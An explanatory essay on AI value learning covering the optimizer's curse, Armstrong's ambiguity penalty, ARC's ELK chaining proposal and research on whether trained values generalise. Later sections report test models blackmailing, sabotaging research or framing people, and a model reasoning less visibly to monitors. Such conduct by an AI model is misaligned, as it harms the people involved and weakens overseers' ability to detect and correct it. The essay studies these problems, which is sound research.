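Suppose an AI considers 1,000 far cases for Kate, such as new senses, new drugs and new ways of living, and all of them are truly worth 0 to her. It relies on Harry's ratings. His errors follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, so he rates about half the cases too high and half too low. The AI picks the case with the highest rating. The highest of 1,000 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the middle, so

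$$\text{highest rating} \approx 3.24 \times 2 \approx 6.5$$

The AI expects to give Kate 6.5 but gives her 0. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Harry isn't biased, and the whole error comes from picking the highest rating. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) derives an exact formula for a similar effect when researchers test several treatments on the same patients and report the best one. Even if no treatment works, the best result will look good on average.

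Kate could also miss out on a better job. Suppose the job is worth 5 to her and Harry judges its value correctly. At least one of the 1,000 far cases will get a rating above 5 about 99.8% of the time, so the AI would almost always pass over the job. Harry's underestimates do less harm, because the AI leaves those cases alone.

Asking more people helps a lot only if they make different mistakes. The table shows the average amount by which the top rating is too high.

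| Cases the AI considers | Harry alone | Average of 100 people with unrelated errors | Average of 100 people who share half their error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.7 | 1.0 | 6.9 |

In the last column, half the variance in each person's errors is common to everyone, as it might be if they all overlooked how people adapt to illness. Averaging people's ratings removes only the other half. Because every case is truly worth 0, a correlation of 0.5 between Harry's ratings and Joan's would come entirely from shared errors, even though it would look like moderate agreement about what Kate wants.

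The example is harsh because it assumes that no far case is better than any other. If the true values also varied with a standard deviation of 2, the top-rated case would have a rating of about 9.2 and be worth about 4.6. Kate would get half the value the AI expected, but still far more than she would from a case picked at random. Moderate errors of this kind are more likely to make the outcome disappointing than disastrous.

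Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose Harry rates 999 cases correctly, none of them worth more than 5, but gives a 10 to one more case that would be a catastrophe worth −1,000. He is right 99.9% of the time, but the AI chooses the catastrophe because he rated it highest. Alexander's two people with different concepts of happiness also agreed on 99.9% of questions, but a strong optimiser could find the other 0.1%. Worst-case value learning therefore depends on the largest overestimate among all the cases the AI could bring about, and average agreement is a poor guide to the size of that error.

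### Doing better than people

An AI could avoid much of this danger by doing only what a sensible person would do, since people don't compare a million futures before acting. But people will want AI to make better decisions than they can. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that this requires knowing which of their choices are mistakes. If an AI had a perfectly accurate model of Kate and acted on it, it would do exactly what she would do, including everything she would regret. To do better, it needs a theory of her mistakes, which Christiano called "the main affair", to decide which of her behaviour to keep and which to discard.

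Christiano isolated the difficulty in what he called the easy goal inference problem. The task is to find any reasonable approximation of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, complete knowledge of what that person would do. He thought that even this version was wide open. This concerned him because engineers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, and accuracy doesn't tell them which of a person's decisions to discard.

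Researchers have often assumed that people choose the better option with some random noise. Christiano thought this model was good enough for driving, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped. He thought any principled answer to what the brain is optimising would most likely be something like reproductive success, which is not what people want an AI to pursue for them.

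Harry and Joan can supply part of the missing theory. They would agree that Kate has made a mistake if she puts salt in her tea because she thinks it is sugar, and an AI could learn a lot from judgments like that. They may not agree whether she is making a mistake by refusing to upload her brain. So an AI that goes beyond what people can do has more options to search through and less agreement about mistakes to rely on.

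A reader of Christiano's essay suggested that when a person's preference is unclear, an AI should protect their ability to choose instead of maximising its guess at what they want. This would reduce how much agreement is needed, because the AI would have to know when to hold back rather than what Kate wants in every unfamiliar case.

### Staying away from ambiguous situations

In a 2019 post, *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, Armstrong proposed a rule for holding back. "Distant" here means morally unlike our own situation, and his main example is a race of willing slaves. People normally associate slavery with force, misery and lost freedom, so they can condemn it without deciding which of these they object to. If someone bred a race that loved to serve, these features would no longer all occur together. Douglas Adams imagined a similar case, in which an animal has been bred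 to want to be eaten and recommends its own liver to diners.

Once such beings exist, Armstrong sees no point in freeing slaves who want to serve. It is less clear whether anyone should change their wants, and whether gentle manipulation would be more acceptable than force. But he thinks there is a good case for not creating such beings at all. Robots without consciousness could do the work, and people could eat meat grown in a vat.

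His rule automatically penalizes any situation in which the usual associations of a strong preference no longer hold. Without the penalty, an AI might have little reason to avoid such situations, because people's preferences usually weaken in them. For example, someone who hates slavery because it is cruel objects less to slavery without cruelty.

The rule can produce agreement about what to do even when observers disagree about what someone wants. Harry valued uploading at 114 for Kate and Joan valued it at 60, while staying as she is was worth 100. A penalty of 20 for ambiguity lowers their figures to 94 and 40, so both conclude that Kate should stay as she is. If she were about to die, so that staying as she is was worth 0, both would conclude that she should upload. They never have to settle whether the upload would be Kate. But if the penalty were 10 and staying as she is was worth 100,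 Harry's figure would be 104 and he would still recommend uploading. Kate's behaviour doesn't show how large the penalty should be.

Armstrong meant the penalty to apply only at first, and other preferences can outweigh it. He points out that the traditional associations around sexuality already no longer hold, and that people might be happy with the result on reflection. He also expects to accept some future changes to the human condition that would initially worry him. An AI that applied the penalty without these limits might have resisted changes that many people now welcome.

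One commenter thought the penalty followed from the asymmetry between overestimates and underestimates. If an AI keeps track of how uncertain each rating is, it will distrust high ratings of unfamiliar cases without needing a special rule. Suppose the true values of options vary around 0 with standard deviation $\tau$, and a rating's error has standard deviation $\sigma$. The best estimate of an option's value is then

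$$\text{estimate} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2} \times \text{rating}$$

Let $\tau$ be 2. For a familiar job with a rating of 5 and a typical error of 0.5, the estimate is about 4.7. For a strange implant with a rating of 8 and a typical error of 2, the estimate is 4, so the AI chooses the job. Armstrong said he would consider the argument, and when someone asked again four years later, he said he believed he agreed.

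The correction works only if the AI knows how large the errors are. If it treated the implant as a familiar option with a typical error of 0.5, its estimate would be 7.5 and it would choose the implant. Kate's reports could show the usual size of Harry's errors about jobs, but nobody has comparable data on his errors about implants that don't exist.

### What the rule leaves open

Armstrong admits that his rule is biased towards the status quo, but he thinks caution is justified when the values are in doubt. A commenter tested this with the reverse case, a world where everyone is happier than we are because their desires never conflict, but nobody can conceive of liberty. If we wouldn't force those people to become like us, the commenter argued, it is hard to see why our own starting point deserves special treatment. Armstrong replied that he was trying to work out the values of actual people,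 so their current values have to come first. We might leave the people in that world alone and still prefer not to create it.

That is a reasonable answer for an AI working for Kate, but it doesn't make the status quo safe. If she has a fatal disease and the only treatment would alter her personality, refusing it also has drastic consequences.

An AI also has to recognise which situations are ambiguous. Disagreement between Harry and Joan could make an AI safer by warning it of ambiguity. But they may both be confident and wrong, as healthy people were about life on dialysis, and then the AI gets no warning. Suppose the AI correctly excludes 99% of the 1,000 worthless cases as ambiguous. It still chooses among the ten it missed, and the top rating is about 3.1 too high. If it searches a million cases, it misses 10,000, and the top rating is about 7.7 too high, which is worse than searching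 1,000 cases with no exclusions.

Some ambiguous situations will also arise without anyone choosing them. Armstrong's favourite example is the start of the American Civil War. The constitution seemed to forbid states to secede, but nobody had decided whether the president could stop them. Abraham Lincoln's predecessor concluded that the federal government couldn't prevent secession, while Lincoln claimed war powers to do so. Both presidents had to take a position and could cite precedents for it.

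Armstrong later warned that such situations can involve enormous stakes. Imperfect brain uploads might end death and most suffering, but change people's personalities or erase some of their memories. If a rival company or country began offering them, Kate's AI would have to help her respond, even if it would never have introduced them itself. Avoiding ambiguity can also mean accepting other risks. Armstrong asks whether people would accept a 1% higher risk of extinction to avoid outcomes such as a race of willing slaves. An AI told only to avoid ambiguous situations could not determine whether that tradeoff was acceptable.

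### One day at a time

People could approach distant situations gradually instead of avoiding them. Kate can't say what she would want in a thousand years, but she can say fairly well whether she would trust the person she is likely to be tomorrow. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, sketches a way to build an AI's goals from judgments like this. ARC presented the report as part of a plan to solve alignment "in the worst case".

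The proposal assumes that researchers have solved the report's main problem, getting an AI to answer clear questions honestly about what it knows. Kate could then ask about different versions of herself 24 hours from now. In one future, the AI locks her door and she eats dinner, while in another it leaves the door open and she misses a meal. She picks the future self she would most like to hand the next decision to. That Kate picks a later one, and so on through a long chain. The AI chooses its actions today by predicting how much the last person in the chain would like the results.

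By the time Kate judges brain implants or life on another planet, she will have had years to understand them, so she never has to judge a distant future with only her current understanding. She may also hand the decisions over to someone else if she expects that person to make them more wisely.

The AI doesn't need to predict this person's opinions in detail either. It can keep people safe, gain resources and influence on their behalf, and wait for them to decide how to use both. *How is ARC planning to use ELK* describes the aim as giving people the time and safety to work out what they want, while keeping their options open. On this view, people should decide when AI gets involved in that process, without competition between developers forcing the decision.

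The main worry is that small errors could add up. Suppose each day's Kate passes on 99.9% of what she cares about to the next. After ten years, what remains is

$$0.999^{3650} \approx 0.026$$

or less than 3%. To keep 90% over ten years, she would have to pass on about 99.997% each day. Losses in real life needn't compound like this, because people also remember and recover old values. But the example shows that every step can look almost perfect while the whole journey goes badly wrong.

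ARC's report accepts the risk but argues that people already take it, because their daily choices affect who they will become and they hope each new self will choose well. This comparison is fair for slow, accidental change. It is less reassuring if a powerful AI has searched through thousands of possible tomorrows, because the AI could find a series of harmless-looking steps that leads to a future Kate would have hated.

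The report also considers this danger. Suppose someone who wants to fill the world with paperclips chooses a ten-second advertisement for Kate to watch. Five years later she loves paperclips, although she never noticed anything suspicious. If the AI relied on that future Kate's judgment, it would conclude that the advertisement had done her good. The report suggests also considering all the other advertisements that would have looked equally harmless to her beforehand. Nearly all the Kates who watched those would still think filling the world with paperclips was a terrible idea, so the AI should go by what most of them would say. This counters the selection problem by replacing one chosen verdict with an average over many.

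But an average can also be wrong. In one of the report's examples, people slowly go mad unless they breathe air of a particular composition. Most atmospheres an AI could give them would then drive them mad, so the average Kate would be mad. The AI would have to know that ordinary air deserves special trust because people are adapted to it. ARC's researchers suggest keeping people in conditions like those they are used to where possible, which brings back some of Armstrong's bias towards the status quo.

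Small steps also help less when a change is all or nothing. Someone could try to make uploading gradual by replacing Kate's neurons one at a time. Harry and Joan might approve every replacement, because Kate seems the same each evening, and still disagree about whether the person at the end is Kate. The report describes its proposal as an illustration and leaves open whether a series of small steps would lead to a good outcome.

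### Teaching an AI to extend a concept

Armstrong's more ambitious answer is to have the AI extend human values to new situations itself. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 AXRP interview, he compares this to how physicists kept the concept of energy but adjusted it when relativity overturned their picture of the world. An old concept can have one clear successor or several. For example, "temperature" once covered both how hot something feels and how its particles behave, which are now separate subjects.

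In his example, every smiling face in an AI's training photographs has the word "happy" written on it, and every unsmiling face has "sad". The AI gets a reward for "happy" pictures, which could mean smiles or the written word. Later it learns to change the writing, so a picture can have the word "happy" without a smile. The AI should then notice that its goal has become ambiguous, work out the possible meanings and find out which one people intended.

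Even listing the possible meanings takes some judgment. In a related experiment, each image showed one handwritten digit above another, always two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but an AI could use the upper left curve of either zero, or hundreds of other small pieces. Armstrong's team found that new, unlabelled images could help the AI choose among these features. If it is given many images with a zero above a one, distinguishing the top digit from the bottom one starts to matter.

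In 2026 he proposed a three-stage research programme on what he now calls value generalisation. First, an AI would learn to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters to people's values. A car painted a new colour is unfamiliar but harmless, while a copied brain is harder to judge. The AI would then select the relevant concepts so that it could ask a person a useful question. Finally, it would extend people's values correctly with less and less help.

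Armstrong thinks the middle stage is especially hard for language models because the verdict depends so much on the description. In an old story, Plato defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. Armstrong described the chicken to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, as a small, pale fellow who was too stupid to be human. The model answered that the fellow was clearly human and suggested that the objector use a chicken instead. This shows how an AI could reason well from a description and still reach the wrong answer by not checking whether the description was fair, though one trick question is weak evidence about a model's general ability.

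So far, Armstrong's group has published a benchmark and results for image classification, and he reports promising early results on simple tasks in which AI agents tend to learn the wrong goal. The three stages for capable AI systems are still a plan. In the interview, he said no theory guarantees or rules out that concepts can be extended safely, so people would have to find out by experiment. He also expects the research to make AI more capable in general, because a system that can extend the concept of suffering to new beings can probably extend other concepts.

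His standard is that an AI should extend human values at least as well as a person would. This doesn't require everyone to agree, since an AI would pass if it extended "survival" the way either Harry or Joan does. But a person's errors do limited damage partly because people consider few options. An AI that made the same errors while searching a million far cases would choose the ones where those errors were largest. To be safe in the worst case, it would have to notice its own mistakes better than people notice theirs, or stop and ask more often.

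### Do trained values carry over?

Anthropic has tested a more modest kind of generalisation on existing models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well reduced its rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

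Training the model to advise people facing their own ethical dilemmas worked better. It reduced bad behaviour as much as training on a set of AI dilemmas 28 times the size, and the model also did better on a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to address blackmail.

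These results show that training can affect behaviour in situations quite unlike the training examples. But nearly everyone agrees that blackmail is wrong, so the models were extending a clear rule to a new setting, and nobody had to decide what a concept like survival means when a brain can be copied. Kutasov and colleagues also say their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other scenarios, and that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

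Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found something closer to Harry and Joan's problem. They first gave two models documents describing different principles, then trained both on the same examples. The models generalised from those examples to different values. Developers can use this to steer a model towards the values they want, but they have to know which principles to write down. It also means two models could match on every training example and still diverge later.

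Later in the year, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, was less encouraging. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that their most obvious method barely worked. Together, the two accounts suggest that values can carry over to different situations, but developers can't yet rely on it.

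### A guarantee, or good behaviour and correction

Tests can't provide a worst-case guarantee, because they cover only some situations and a strong optimiser may end up in the others. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) starts with getting an AI to follow instructions where it has no real chance to go rogue, but that behaviour then has to carry over to situations where it does have one. Developers can't safely practise on those situations, because they might not recover from a single failure.

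From this point of view, agreement on typical cases is mainly a starting point. Observers would also have to agree about which outcomes are catastrophic, and the AI would have to recognise them all, including any that every observer had overlooked. An AI could come closer to this standard by refusing to do anything unfamiliar, but then it couldn't help Kate when she faces something new.

One argument for accepting good typical behaviour is that people have never had a worst-case guarantee about one another. Parents, doctors and governments all misjudge what people want, and societies survive because others notice and correct the mistakes. Some AI systems may already compare well with people. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger considered whether he would choose the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus or that of a median human.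 He thought it would be close and that he would probably pick Claude, but he remained very worried about future models.

His worry makes sense even if the AI typically behaves excellently, because people can't correct every mistake. Suppose an AI misjudges what people want in one decision in 1,000, and people can notice and reverse 99% of those mistakes. One decision in 100,000 then does permanent harm. That would be a remarkable record for a human adviser, but a system that makes 100,000 such decisions has about a 63% chance of making at least one permanent mistake. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the mistake could be. Most people would accept the risk if the AI only manages their diaries, but they might not if it can alter their brains.

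People also have to be able to see the mistakes. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may reveal less about why it acted. A mistake that changes what Kate wants could also make her approve of the mistake, as with the operation that made lettuce taste better than cake. Relying on correction therefore still requires Harry and Joan to agree in advance on which changes to Kate would make her later approval worthless.
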